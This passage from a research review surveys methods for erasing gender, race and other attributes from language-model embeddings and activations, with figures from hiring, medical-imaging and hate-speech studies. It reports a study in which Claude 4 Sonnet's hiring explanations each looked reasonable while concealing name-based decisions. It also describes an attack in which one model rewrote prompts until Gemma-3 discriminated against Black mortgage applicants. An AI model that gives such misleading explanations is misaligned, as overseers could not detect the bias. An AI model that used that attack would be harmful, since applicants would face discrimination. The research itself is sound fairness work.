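With 50 dimensions, LEOPARD almost eliminated what this probe could recover, but the occupation classifier lost more than half its advantage over chance. Gender and occupation are strongly associated in these biographies, so some loss was to be expected.

The same experiments also provide evidence that removing gender makes decisions fairer. For each occupation, Saillenfest and Lemberger compared the share of women whom the classifier correctly recognised with the share of men. The typical gap was 0.156 with the original embeddings, 0.106 when LEOPARD kept 250 dimensions, and 0.082 when it kept 50. Keeping 250 dimensions therefore achieved most of the improvement, and it left occupation accuracy at 70.1%. The original classifier also tended to recognise women more easily in occupations with more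 women. The correlation between the gap and the share of women was 0.84 with the original embeddings and 0.13 with 250 dimensions. An employer who wants fairer shortlists may not need to erase gender completely.

Erasing race reduced task accuracy less in a second dataset, DIAL, which consists of tweets labelled as African American English or Standard American English. KRaM reduced the accuracy of the race probe from 88.0% to 53.7%, where guessing would score 50%. Accuracy at telling happy tweets from sad ones fell only from 75.8% to 73.9%. This version of the dataset was balanced so that dialect and sentiment were unrelated, which removes the conflict He and colleagues described between erasure and the task. Akbari and colleagues unbalanced the same dataset, for example by making 80% of happy tweets and 20% of sad ones African American English, and found that erasure reduced task accuracy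 more as the imbalance grew. Real data is more likely to resemble the unbalanced version.

### Tracing the cost of nonlinear erasure

Akbari and colleagues' method, Obliviator, removes an attribute gradually. In each round, it trains a small network to rewrite the embeddings so that they depend less on gender, using a measure that can detect nonlinear relationships. It then rearranges the result to make the useful information easier to preserve in the next round. The researchers test the embeddings after every round, so they can plot how much occupation accuracy falls with each further reduction in leakage.

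In Akbari and colleagues' tests on Bias in Bios, Obliviator reduced the accuracy of gender probes to the majority-class baseline. The best competing method left accuracy 8 points above the baseline on frozen BERT embeddings, and 14 points above it after BERT was fine-tuned to predict occupation. KRaM was one of the competing methods, so it must have left accuracy at least 8 points above the baseline on the frozen embeddings. In Saillenfest and Lemberger's experiment, KRaM left it less than 3 points above. Akbari and colleagues trained several kinds of nonlinear probe and reported the most accurate, which may explain much of the difference. Leakage scores depend on the probe as well as the erasure method, so results from different papers cannot be ranked against each other.

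The accuracy lost to erasure also depended on the language model. Obliviator, when given occupation labels, removed gender from the embeddings of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with only a mild loss of occupation accuracy. Akbari and colleagues infer that the trade-off reflects associations a particular model has learned, and not necessarily a link in the real world. That is partly right, but the limit that Zhao and Gordon proved for complete erasure would still apply to a better model, because women in these biographies are much more likely than men to be nurses. An eraser given occupation labels may also preserve occupation while removing information that another user would need.

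### Keeping edits close to natural embeddings

*MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) is based on the idea that real embeddings fill only a small part of the available space, so an edit that moves an embedding outside this region may damage other information in it. The method trains a nonlinear gender probe and finds the change to each embedding that would most affect the probe's prediction. It then keeps only the part of that change along directions in which similar, unedited embeddings vary. The embedding moves by at most a tenth of the average distance to its neighbours. The process repeats for 60 rounds, with a new probe trained every eight to look for gender information that the previous one missed.

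The full version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and then removes the two directions in which the spread of embeddings differs most between groups. Avitan and colleagues tested it in 119 settings. Thirty-nine paired each of 13 language models with each of three concepts, including gender in Bias in Bios. The other 80 covered 40 labels for face photographs, each tested with two different sets of other labels to preserve.

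For gender, the baseline was 53.9%. Averaged over the 13 models, a nonlinear probe scored 74.3% after LEACE and 53.9% after MANCE++, and occupation accuracy fell by 1.4 points. These averages come from a test that allowed accuracy to fall by up to 5 points. MANCE++ reached the baseline for 12 of the 13 models under that limit, but for only three when the limit was 1 point. A variant not confined to the natural region had more leakage and exceeded the accuracy limit more often, which supports the idea behind the method.

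On the photographs, the loss from erasure again depended on which labels the researchers wanted to preserve. With a permitted loss of 1 point, MANCE++ reduced 35 of the 40 labels to the baseline when the labels to preserve were the ones least correlated with the target, but only 15 when they were the most correlated. In the most correlated case, for example, it had to erase "male" while preserving "wearing lipstick" and "no beard".

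These are the best results so far for removing gender efficiently, but they rest on a fairly weak probe. The probe that measured the final leakage had a quarter as many hidden units as those that guided the erasure, and trained for a quarter as many steps. One result suggests that it sometimes failed to detect gender. For Gemma-3-12B, it scored 53.9% after LEACE alone, but 60.6% after LEACE and the second step together. The second step cannot have added information about gender, so the probe must have missed some after LEACE alone. Avitan and colleagues also seem to have picked the best round using the same test biographies on which they reported the score, which would slightly inflate the results. They acknowledge that someone may still be able to recover the concept even when a probe fails to.

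### Surgeons and nurses

A probe run on everyone at once can miss information that matters to someone who already knows a person's occupation. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, tested for this conditional leakage among the surgeons and nurses in Bias in Bios. In their test set, about 90% of the women were nurses and 87% of the men were surgeons. This association between gender and occupation is about as strong as the one between chest tubes and collapsed lungs in He and colleagues' X-rays.

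They adjusted each eraser to preserve as much profession accuracy as possible while keeping leakage to an ordinary linear probe below 10, on a scale from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect prediction). They then trained separate linear probes on the surgeons and the nurses, and a nonlinear probe on everyone. Always guessing "nurse" would have been right 58.2% of the time.

| Eraser | Gender leakage within a profession | Gender leakage to a nonlinear probe | Profession accuracy |
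|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6 | 98.9 | 96.8% |
| LEACE | 95.1 | 98.1 | 76.6% |
| SPLINCE | 94.6 | 97.5 | 76.5% |
| LEOPARD | 95.0 | 98.0 | 76.6% |
| Obliviator | 86.4 | 93.4 | 75.1% |
| KRaM | 58.7 | 76.6 | 68.2% |

After LEACE, the embeddings pass the ordinary linear test and are much less useful for predicting profession, but they still reveal gender almost perfectly among people in the same job. An employer hiring only nurses would be looking at such a group. SPLINCE preserved no more accuracy than LEACE, as expected for classifiers trained from scratch.

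LEOPARD and Obliviator look much worse here than in their developers' experiments because Pont and Garth tuned them only against a linear probe. The embeddings had already been compressed to 128 dimensions, and LEOPARD could meet a linear target without discarding many of them. Its results are almost the same as LEACE's. The comparison is therefore unfair to methods designed for nonlinear erasure, but a company could realistically tune a nonlinear eraser with a linear audit too, and get little more than linear protection.

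Pont and Garth also tried training a small network to separate gender from profession before applying LEACE. This raised profession accuracy from 76.6% to 94.7%, and the score on the ordinary linear test stayed low. Within a profession, however, leakage was 95.8 and the nonlinear probe reached 98.6, so a better probe could still recover gender.

### Attributes that nobody has labelled

All these methods need training data labelled with each person's gender or dialect. Labels for body size and sexuality are seldom available, because few people state their weight in a biography and many do not disclose their sexuality. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists privacy, legal restrictions and missing data as reasons that organisations lack such labels, and notes that a model may infer the attributes anyway.

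The benchmarks contain only rough substitutes. The face photograph dataset has a "chubby" label, which records an annotator's impression. In a dataset of online comments, Pont and Garth combined mentions of women, men, transgender people, and gay, straight and bisexual people into one yes-or-no label called "gender". Like the hate speech labels described earlier, that label records what a comment is about, not who wrote it.

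Too few labels would also weaken LEACE. Suppose a company has 768-dimensional embeddings of 10,000 labelled texts, 5% of them by gay writers. The formula from He and colleagues gives a rough upper estimate of 0.82 for a linear probe's AUC on new texts. Guessing would score 0.5.

Wrong labels do less harm if the errors are random. If some gay writers are labelled straight regardless of how they write, the measured difference between the groups shrinks but keeps its direction, so LEACE would still remove the correct direction given enough data. But people who disclose their sexuality online may write about it more often than those who don't. An eraser fitted to their texts might remove the topic and leave subtler clues to everyone else's sexuality.

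*Erasure of Unaligned Attributes from Neural Representations* (2023) describes a way to erase an attribute even when a company has texts and a set of attribute values but does not know which value belongs to which text. The algorithm alternates between guessing the match and removing the directions that best fit it.

Shao and colleagues propose H-SAL, which uses the "About Me" text in a writer's profile instead of attribute labels. This text may mention a job, a university or a native language. They tested the method on answers from four Stack Exchange communities, where the task was to predict whether other users had found an answer helpful. H-SAL embeds each answer and its writer's profile separately, finds the directions in which the two embeddings vary together most strongly, and deletes those directions from the answer's embedding. One edit can therefore weaken several personal signals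 at once.

Shao and colleagues evaluated the method on gender, country, display name, reputation and level of activity. They report that it often matched or outperformed erasure with explicit labels at reducing differences between groups, though it sometimes made helpfulness predictions less accurate. This loss of accuracy is unsurprising, because a profile that mentions a degree in linguistics also provides information about the writer's expertise. The gender labels used for evaluation came from matching display names against lists of baby names in England and Wales, so they are uncertain too.

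The method works only if the profile, the answer and the attribute share the same signal. Shao and colleagues give a bound that shows how strong the link has to be. In the most favourable case, if the answer's embedding has a correlation of $a$ with the profile, and the profile has a correlation of $b$ with the attribute, the correlation between the answer and the attribute is at least:

$$ab - \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

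If $a$ and $b$ are both 0.9, the correlation is at least 0.62. If both are 0.7, the lower bound is slightly negative, so it does not guarantee a positive correlation. Profiles on a programming forum probably reveal much about nationality and very little about weight, so H-SAL is unlikely to help with body size unless a company has more revealing text, which would create its own privacy problem. The company would still need body-size labels for some people to check whether the erasure had worked.

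### Fairness in new hospitals

Some of the strongest evidence in favour of removal comes from models that learned to encode less demographic information during training. In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI in Real-World Generalization* (*Nature Medicine*, 2024), Yuzhe Yang, Haoran Zhang and colleagues trained many disease classifiers on chest X-rays and repeated parts of the analysis on skin and eye images. Some training methods gave disadvantaged groups more weight, and others used an adversary to discourage the network from encoding demographics. They then tested the chest X-ray models on data from other hospitals.

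Correcting for demographic shortcuts made models fairer on data like their training data, but the advantage often disappeared on other data. The models that stayed fairest in new hospitals were often those that encoded the least demographic information. A plausible reason is that shortcuts depend on local conditions. If older patients at one hospital are much more likely to have a disease, a model can gain accuracy there by estimating age, but the same shortcut will cause errors at a hospital where the relationship is weaker.

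This supports reducing demographic encoding when a hospital buys a model trained elsewhere and cannot retrain it. It does not show that the encoding caused the unfairness, since training methods that reduce it can also change other parts of the model. Kim and colleagues later found that removing the linear traces of race from chest X-ray embeddings did not narrow the racial gaps in diagnostic accuracy, which is a reason to doubt a causal link. A hospital choosing between models could reasonably count low demographic encoding in a model's favour, but it would still need to measure accuracy for each group among its own patients.

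### From embeddings to generated text

A classifier of X-rays or biographies can work directly from an erased embedding, but a chatbot has to turn its activations into sentences. Avitan and colleagues point out that Obliviator may return embeddings with a different number of entries from the originals, which an engineer could not simply put back into the model. Embeddings that keep their original size can be put back, but the model's later layers would then process them, and testing stored embeddings with a probe cannot show what the model would write.

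## Experiments that weaken or strengthen attributes inside language models

Researchers can change a model's activations while it runs and see how its answers change. Three experiments from 2025 did this for race, gender or education, and their results seem to support different policies. In one, neutralising a model's representations of race and gender made its hiring decisions fairer. In another, strengthening a model's representation of race reduced its stereotyping. The third reduced racial and gender stereotyping in a model that could still recognise which group a name suggested.

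### Neutralising race and gender in résumé screening

Karvonen and Marks first gave models real IT résumés, changing only the candidate's name and pronouns, and asked whether to offer an interview. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. The open models' interview rates for Black and White candidates differed by less than two percentage points.

They then made the prompts more realistic. Some versions named the company and the job's location and quoted the company's careers page. Others told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps in interview rates rose to as much as 12 points, always in favour of Black candidates over White ones and women over men. With text from Meta's careers page, the racial gap in Mistral Small rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points when they could answer only yes or no.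 Asking for a brief explanation first removed those gaps, but they returned when the prompt also included the top 10% instruction. Deleting the passages in Meta's text that praise diversity made little difference, which suggests that they don't explain the direction of the bias.

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports the same preference for women in five models that screened Japanese-style résumés, even when the prompt told them to ignore the candidate's name and gender.

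Because instructions had failed, Karvonen and Marks edited the activations of four open models. They used affine concept editing, a method that Thomas Marshall and colleagues had developed while studying how models refuse requests. The procedure has four steps, which they carried out separately for race and gender at every layer:

1. Run two groups of texts through the model, such as descriptions of people with typically White and typically Black names. Average the activations of each group to get $r_+$ and $r_-$.
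2. Subtract one average from the other and divide each entry by its standard deviation, $\sigma$, which measures how much that entry normally varies. Scale the result to length one to get the direction $u$.
3. Find the midpoint, $b$, between the positions of the two averages along $u$.
4. While the model processes a résumé, move every activation $v$ to that midpoint.

The last two steps are:

$$b = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(r_+ \cdot u + r_- \cdot u\right), \qquad v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u$$

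In the earlier two-entry example, the activation $(5, 10)$ was at position 11 along $u = (0.6, 0.8)$, and the midpoint was 9. The edit moves this activation to the midpoint by subtracting $2u$, which gives $(3.8, 8.4)$. It would move an activation at position 7 to the midpoint by adding $2u$, so the two would no longer differ along this direction.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives less weight to entries that vary a lot for other reasons, and it reduced the damage to the Gemma-3 models. Unlike LEACE, however, the edit doesn't fully equalise the groups' averages. Suppose the averages differ by 2 in each of two entries, and the second entry normally varies ten times as much as the first. The direction then lies almost entirely along the first entry, and after the edit the averages still differ by about 1.8 in the second. A linear probe could use that difference to predict race, so fairer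 decisions are not evidence that race had become unreadable.

The edit reduced the gaps to under 2.5 points in all cases and under 1 point in most. The table shows what else changed. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The acceptance rates come from the realistic prompts.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
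| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to correcting bias, but that can't fully explain the 13.5-point rise in Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate. If two equally large groups are 12 points apart, raising the lower group's rate to match the higher one lifts the average by only 6 points. The edit probably made this model more lenient towards everyone.

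A useful check would be to compare the edited model's decisions with its decisions on résumés that reveal nothing about race or gender. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) applied this check to models that were told to ignore race and gender. The instruction mostly reduced bias, but it moved the models' answers further from those they gave without that information.

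The college test compared Morehouse and Howard, both historically Black, with Emory and Georgetown. The models favoured candidates from the Black colleges. The racial gap reached 7.6 points across this test and one with a highly selective employer, and the edit again brought it below 2.5 points.

Other lines on a résumé can reveal ethnicity too. In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash inferred ethnicity from anonymised résumés with a macro-F1 of 0.88, which fell to 0.11 when the résumés omitted candidates' languages. An employer could delete that line, but languages are often a real qualification. Editing the model internally might reduce the bias without removing the qualification.

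The models' explanations never mentioned race or gender, so reading them would not have exposed the bias. In a test where Claude 4 Sonnet favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points, it changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name and pronouns changed. One of these résumés described a long career in military IT, and the model's explanations for its two decisions would each look reasonable on their own. It accepted "Tamika Williams", writing that the skills would transfer to a private company, and rejected "Todd Baker", citing the lack of experience at modern technology companies.

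### Making a model more aware of race

In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) studied alignment, the further training companies use to make a model follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. They compared Llama 3 70B before and after this training, using 9,232 prompts of two kinds. The explicit prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement, such as that black is more related to "grenade" and white to "walkman". The implicit prompts listed the two objects and asked the model to write "black" or "white" after each, using each word once. Other prompts used words for guilt and innocence, or pleasant and unpleasant adjectives.

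Alignment cut biased answers to the explicit prompts from 49.6% to 8.13%, but raised biased answers to the implicit prompts from 64.1% to 91.4%. Random pairing would give 50% on the implicit prompts.

Sun and colleagues suspected that the aligned model was treating "black" and "white" as colours. When they told it to consider the words purely as colours, the figure hardly changed, at 93.6%. When they replaced the words with typically Black and White names, such as DeShawn and Jake, the figure fell to 38.5%, meaning the model was somewhat more likely to pair the White name with the negative word.

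They looked for the same pattern in the activations of the smaller Llama 3 8B. They took the activation for "black" or "white" from an implicit prompt and inserted it into a question that asked whether a word referred to race or color. Their "race blind score" is the resulting change in the probability of "color" minus the change in the probability of "race":

$$r_{\text{blind}} = \Delta P_{\text{color}} - \Delta P_{\text{race}}$$

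In the aligned model, the score was 0.188 for ordinary implicit prompts, 0.189 when the prompt specified colours, and −0.345 for names. In the model without alignment, it was close to zero in every case. According to the researchers, the aligned model has learned to avoid racial stereotypes but applies this training only when it represents the topic as race. They call the failure to represent it that way race blindness.

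If this is right, strengthening the representation of race should reduce the bias. Sun and colleagues recorded the activations for "black" and "white" in the phrase "Race: black and white", then used them to replace the activations of the same words in implicit prompts. In the 8B model, biased answers fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. Substitution in early layers worked best, and after layer 18 it had little or no effect.

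Fine-tuning worked better. After training on 431 examples that used "black" and "white" to mean races, the model gave biased answers to 42.4% of the implicit prompts. Fine-tuning only the early layers worked equally well. It also reduced biased answers to explicit prompts from 61.1% to 11.5%, and to questions about Black and White people in a standard bias test from 46.5% to 26.4%. When the researchers fine-tuned the late layers or all layers, the model failed to give a clear answer about 17% of the time, compared with 0.7% before fine-tuning.

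The substitution experiment tests the explanation better than the fine-tuning experiment does, because the fine-tuning examples taught the model more than the meaning of two words. In one example, the answer stated that White and Black employees experience workplace ethics policies differently because of uneven enforcement. A model trained on many such sentences may simply learn to be careful about discrimination.

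However, the substitution experiment used only 40 prompts for each measurement, and it left the model well above 50%. The 8B model gave biased answers to 61.1% of the explicit prompts, compared with 8.13% for the 70B model, so the two may not respond to race in the same way. All the models came from one family.

The implicit test also may not measure racial bias. If the model represents "black" only as a colour, pairing it with "grenade" might reflect the colour of weapons or the use of black as a symbol of evil. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever a reader could plausibly interpret it as racial. That standard is reasonable for published text, which can offend people whatever produced it. But an association that meets it doesn't show that the model would treat a Black person worse, and the results with names suggest that it might not.

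### Separating stereotypes from recognition

In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) tested whether a model can lose a stereotype and still recognise the group. They gave Gemma-2-9B lists of eight names or occupations and told it to write a label after each one. To test recognition, they had it label names as Asian or Hispanic, for example, because names differ in how common they are among ethnic groups. They tested stereotyping by having it assign a race to occupations such as engineer or janitor, since a person's occupation does not determine their race.

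To measure stereotyping, they compared the labels for each occupation with an even split, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$KL(P \| R) = \sum_{c} P(c) \log \frac{P(c)}{R(c)}$$

Here $P(c)$ is the share of answers that gave the occupation label $c$, and $R(c)$ is the share in an even split. The result is zero if the model uses every label equally often, and it rises as the model increasingly favours one label. In a third task, the model matched occupations with levels of education, and $R$ came from US employment statistics instead.

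The researchers used sparse autoencoders to split the activations into features, then chose 100 features per layer to ablate using one of two methods. The first, attribution, estimated how much each feature raised or lowered the log-probability of the model's answer. The second selected the features whose activity correlated most strongly with a label. For the race and gender rows of the table, they chose the features using names and then tested the effect on occupations.

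| Features ablated | Name recognition | Divergence for occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Race, by attribution | 94.9% → 92.9% | 0.910 → 0.599 |
| Race, by correlation | 94.9% → 95.2% | 0.910 → 1.125 |
| Race, chosen by both methods | 94.9% → 95.1% | 0.910 → 1.784 |
| Gender, by attribution | 87.3% → 88.0% | 0.686 → 0.644 |
| Education, by attribution | Not applicable | 1.692 → 2.969 |
| Education, by correlation | Not applicable | 1.692 → 1.172 |

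Ablating the features selected by attribution reduced racial stereotyping by 34.2% while reducing name recognition by 2.1%. It also reduced gender stereotyping by 6.1% with no loss of recognition. Recognition and stereotyping must therefore depend on partly different features. But the results depended heavily on which features were ablated, and ablating those that both attribution and the second method selected nearly doubled racial stereotyping.

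The averages combine very different results for different occupations. Racial stereotyping fell for engineers and sheriffs and rose for janitors and carpenters. The gender result came almost entirely from cooks, CEOs and supervisors, while most of the 41 occupations showed no change.

The ablated features weren't obviously about race or gender either. Those that Shan and Mueller examined responded to dates, numbers, computer code and technical language. Shan and Mueller suggest that the model treats formal language as a sign of competence and associates competence with particular groups. The features may instead help the model produce orderly lists. If so, ablating them could make the model's labels more random, which would count as a reduction in stereotyping because the target is an even split.

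Two results count against that second explanation. The model could still label names correctly, which it couldn't have done by answering at random. The second result comes from Winogender, a set of sentences in which the model must work out whom a pronoun refers to. On the 240 sentences that contradict a stereotype, such as one with a male nurse, ablating the gender features chosen by attribution raised accuracy from 69.6% to 79.6%. Accuracy on the whole test rose too. The other ways of choosing features did almost as well here, so this doesn't show that attribution finds the right ones.

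*GGSS* (2026) found a similar separation in a model that takes both images and text. A mild version of its edit achieved most of the reduction in racial bias on multiple-choice questions and hardly affected the model's ability to recognise race. The gender-stereotyped gap between nurses and doctors shrank mainly when the edit was stronger.

### Does the attribute matter to the task?

The results of the three experiments may differ because some attributes are relevant to the decision and others are not. Race has no bearing on whether someone can run a computer network, so Karvonen and Marks could neutralise it with little loss of performance. Education does affect which jobs people can do. When Shan and Mueller ablated the education features that attribution had picked, the model fell back on a single common answer. Before the ablation, it gave teachers a bachelor's degree 75% of the time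 and a master's degree 25% of the time. Afterwards, it always answered "bachelor's". For counsellors, it changed from mostly master's degrees to mostly bachelor's.

In that experiment, ablating education features chosen by correlation brought the model's answers 30.7% closer to the employment statistics, so relevance does not fully explain the results. An attribute that matters to a task may be represented in a distorted way, and a well-chosen edit can correct the distortion. "Bias" here means inaccuracy for education, but for race and gender it means any departure from an even split, even where the real workforce is uneven.

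*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from experiments on classifiers. In these experiments, removing demographic information could create new bias when outcomes differed between groups, but ordinarily trained models encoded demographics more strongly than accurate prediction required. The paper recommends reducing the encoding to the lowest level that keeps predictions accurate, robust and fair, rather than removing it entirely. The differences between groups were simulated, so a real hospital or employer would have to use its own records to find the best level.

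Age is a clear example of an attribute that is sometimes relevant. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, studied film recommendations that changed when a conversation contained hints about the user, such as a mention of playground games or the holiday Kwanzaa. Removing the effect of age might stop a model from stereotyping an older user, but they point out that it could also remove a useful protection for a child.

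However, relevance can't explain what Sun and colleagues found. In their experiment, the model did better when it represented race more strongly, even though race is no more relevant to the word "grenade" than to an IT job.

### Ambiguity and safety training

A second difference is how clearly the input indicates race. The names in the résumés made race fairly obvious, whereas "black" and "white" can mean either a colour or a race. Sun and colleagues' results support this distinction, because the stereotype disappeared when they used names. The aligned model's figure in that test was 38.5%, a slight lean towards Black people, which is the same direction as the hiring bias Karvonen and Marks found.

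Alignment may explain both results if it teaches a model to respond more favourably to some groups, which the model can do only when it recognises the group. On this account, associations learned before alignment determine the answer in the word task because the model doesn't recognise race there, while in hiring it recognises race and its more favourable response becomes the bias. Strengthening the model's representation of race would then reduce bias in the word task but might increase it in hiring. Neither team tested this directly by applying both edits to one model and measuring both tasks.

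In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) present evidence that alignment creates this kind of preference. They gave 29 models profiles of candidates for jobs in 177 occupations, with each candidate's race, gender and disability status stated. Aligned models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than others.

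Wang, Shen and Thaler compared ten models before and after alignment and found that alignment made the advantages for women and Black candidates about five times as large and the disadvantage for disabled candidates about two and a half times as large. Before alignment, the models hardly responded to candidates' qualifications either, and alignment made the weight on qualifications roughly three to five times as large. The influence of race and gender therefore grew by a slightly larger factor than that of qualifications, and the influence of disability grew by a smaller one.

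The result for disability shows that recognising a stigmatised group is not enough to protect it. One model family, Olmo 3, has public alignment data, and text advocating equality for disabled people was 40% less common in its safety section than equivalent text about race. In the model's deeper layers, alignment had made disability count against a candidate and made being Black or female count in their favour. The team did not retrain a model on more balanced data, so the idea that the training text caused this difference remains a plausible guess. If it is right, developers could not assume that alignment would also protect people with a less familiar stigma, such as high body weight.

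Whether a model favours or penalises a candidate because of race can also depend on the wording of the job advertisement. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that some models favoured non-White candidates when the advertisement used inclusive language and penalised them when it emphasised "cultural fit". The effect depended on the prompt stating the candidate's group. Strengthening the model's representation of race could therefore increase both the advantage and the penalty, whereas successfully neutralising it should reduce both, which is a reason to neutralise race in models used for hiring.

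*Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) extends the comparison between implicit and explicit bias to seven kinds of task and nine kinds of bias, including caste and region. Its results also depend on the task, so passing a test of explicit bias is weak evidence of how a model behaves otherwise.

A model can also represent race internally and still treat applicants equally. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Gemma-3-12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name was typically Black or White. Approval rates were equal, although the average difference between the two groups' activations grew through most of the network. Adding large multiples of that difference to the activations reversed many decisions. In Gemma-3, steering applications with White names towards the Black average changed decisions much more than the opposite edit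 did, while in Qwen2.5 the reverse was true.

Tripathy and Buckmann see these hidden representations as a security risk. They found that another language model could gradually rewrite the prompt until Gemma-3 discriminated against Black applicants, and that fine-tuning fewer than 6,000 parameters had a similar effect. This is a reason to remove the representations even when decisions are already fair. The steering results are weaker evidence of danger, because the researchers multiplied the average difference by 5 to 40, a much larger change than a different name would produce. They also could not trace the difference to particular sparse autoencoder features, so a narrow edit like Shan and Mueller's would be difficult.

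### Poor transfer between prompts

An edit is useful in practice only if it works on prompts unlike those used to design it, and earlier work had given reason to doubt that edits do. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, used two small models to make college admissions and hiring decisions about applicants whose names suggested their race. They searched for a set of dimensions instead of subtracting two averages. They wanted a set in which replacing one applicant's values with another's would change the decision as if the applicants had swapped names. In Gemma 2B, the best set had 500 of the model's 2,048 dimensions.

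Giving every applicant the same average values in those dimensions reduced Gemma's bias by 37% to 57%. Instructions were less effective. When the researchers told the model not to discriminate, its bias in hiring more than doubled, and some other instructions made it reject everyone. Editing the dimensions that the researchers found for admissions also reduced bias in hiring. But the edit could fail when they rewrote the admissions prompt or stated the applicant's race directly, and it transferred even less well in a small Llama model.

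Karvonen and Marks had better results than Nguyen and Tan, even though they took their directions from short synthetic descriptions and applied them to long real résumés. They used larger models and edited every layer, either of which might explain the difference. They also compared only Black and White candidates, while Nguyen and Tan included Asian and Latino applicants.

Yan and colleagues tested whether an edit for one attribute leaves others unchanged. For three models, they took conversations that hinted at two attributes, such as race and gender, and removed the direction for one of them. Stereotyped recommendations linked to the target attribute fell significantly in seven of the 18 tests, but those linked to the other attribute stayed the same in only three of those seven. In the best case, removing the gender direction from Mistral-7B lowered the share of gender-stereotyped films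 by 17 percentage points and left the share linked to race almost unchanged. In Qwen3-8B, removing the race direction also removed much of the effect of age.

Some of their largest effects came from edits that go well beyond removal. They multiply the part of the activation that lies along the direction by a strength, $\alpha$, and subtract the result. A strength of 1 is ordinary ablation, which sets the position along the direction to 0. At 5, the highest strength they tried, a position of 3 becomes $3 - 5 \times 3 = -12$. This pushes the model far to the opposite side, so the results at that strength don't show what neutralising the attribute would do.

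Switching off a whole component can also shift the bias to a different group. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) studied CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Switching off one of the components that carried gender bias made the model better at recognising doctors but worse at recognising nurses. The study used the same method for age bias and did not find a small set of components responsible for it.

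Shan and Mueller's method failed after an even smaller change. When they asked Gemma-2-9B to write the label before each name or occupation instead of after it, every race ablation they tried increased racial stereotyping and made the model worse at recognising names. This happened even though they had selected features again for the new format. An employer would need to test an edit on the exact prompts it uses and repeat the test whenever it rewrites them.

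## Experiments that remove identity from training data and hate speech classifiers

Edits to a running model can stop working when someone rewords the prompt. Changing what the model learns might be more reliable, because the change would apply to every prompt. Researchers have tested this by changing pretraining data, the text from which a language model first learns, and the labelled examples used to train hate speech classifiers.

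### What early filters removed

Developers usually filter pretraining data to remove abuse and pornography, not identity, but the filters also remove a good deal of text by and about minorities. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) describes three kinds of pretraining filter. Some block whole websites, some drop any document that contains a banned word, and some use a classifier to score each document.

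One well-documented word list was used to filter C4, a collection of English web pages from April 2019 that Google used to train its T5 model. The list was meant to keep offensive words out of a search engine's suggestions, and it includes "sex". Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared versions of C4 with and without this filter. It had removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the text, probably because longer documents are more likely to contain a listed word. When they sorted 100,000 of the removed documents by topic, only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups covered medicine, law and politics.

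The filter was more likely to remove documents mentioning sexual orientations than those mentioning racial or ethnic groups. Dodge and colleagues read a small sample of the removed pages and found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were not offensive or sexual. Some were about same-sex marriage.

C4's word-list filter removed an estimated 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. These estimates are uncertain because the dialect labels came from a program trained on tweets. The filter also explains only part of the shortage of African American English in C4, because by these figures the dialect made up about 0.11% of documents before filtering and 0.07% after.

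A classifier can recognise abuse that contains no swear words, but developers have to choose the score above which text is removed. Many have used Perspective API, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores a text's toxicity from 0 to 1. In the pretraining data that *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023) analysed, only about 4% of samples scored above 0.5, but 26% scored at least 0.2. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) tested cut-offs of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, any of which would have removed at least a quarter of the data analysed in the 2023 paper.

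In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) measured the effects of such filters by training models with 1.5 billion parameters on differently filtered data. Removing documents with high Perspective scores made the models write less toxic text, but it also made them worse at answering questions and at learning to identify toxic text. Such filtering would therefore weaken a model intended for content moderation. The filter may also have discarded good writing, since the most toxic documents scored higher for quality than the least toxic ones, and books were the most toxic source.

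### Why detoxification harms minority dialects

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) traced the problem to the examples that teach a system what toxicity is. Paid annotators who don't know African American English often mistake it for abuse. A lot of real abuse also targets minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" appear often in comments that annotators correctly label as toxic. A system trained on these labels learns to avoid the dialect and the words along with the abuse.

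The experiments tested methods for detoxifying a model after pretraining, but a pretraining filter that relies on similar labels would have the same fault. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting a text. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words.

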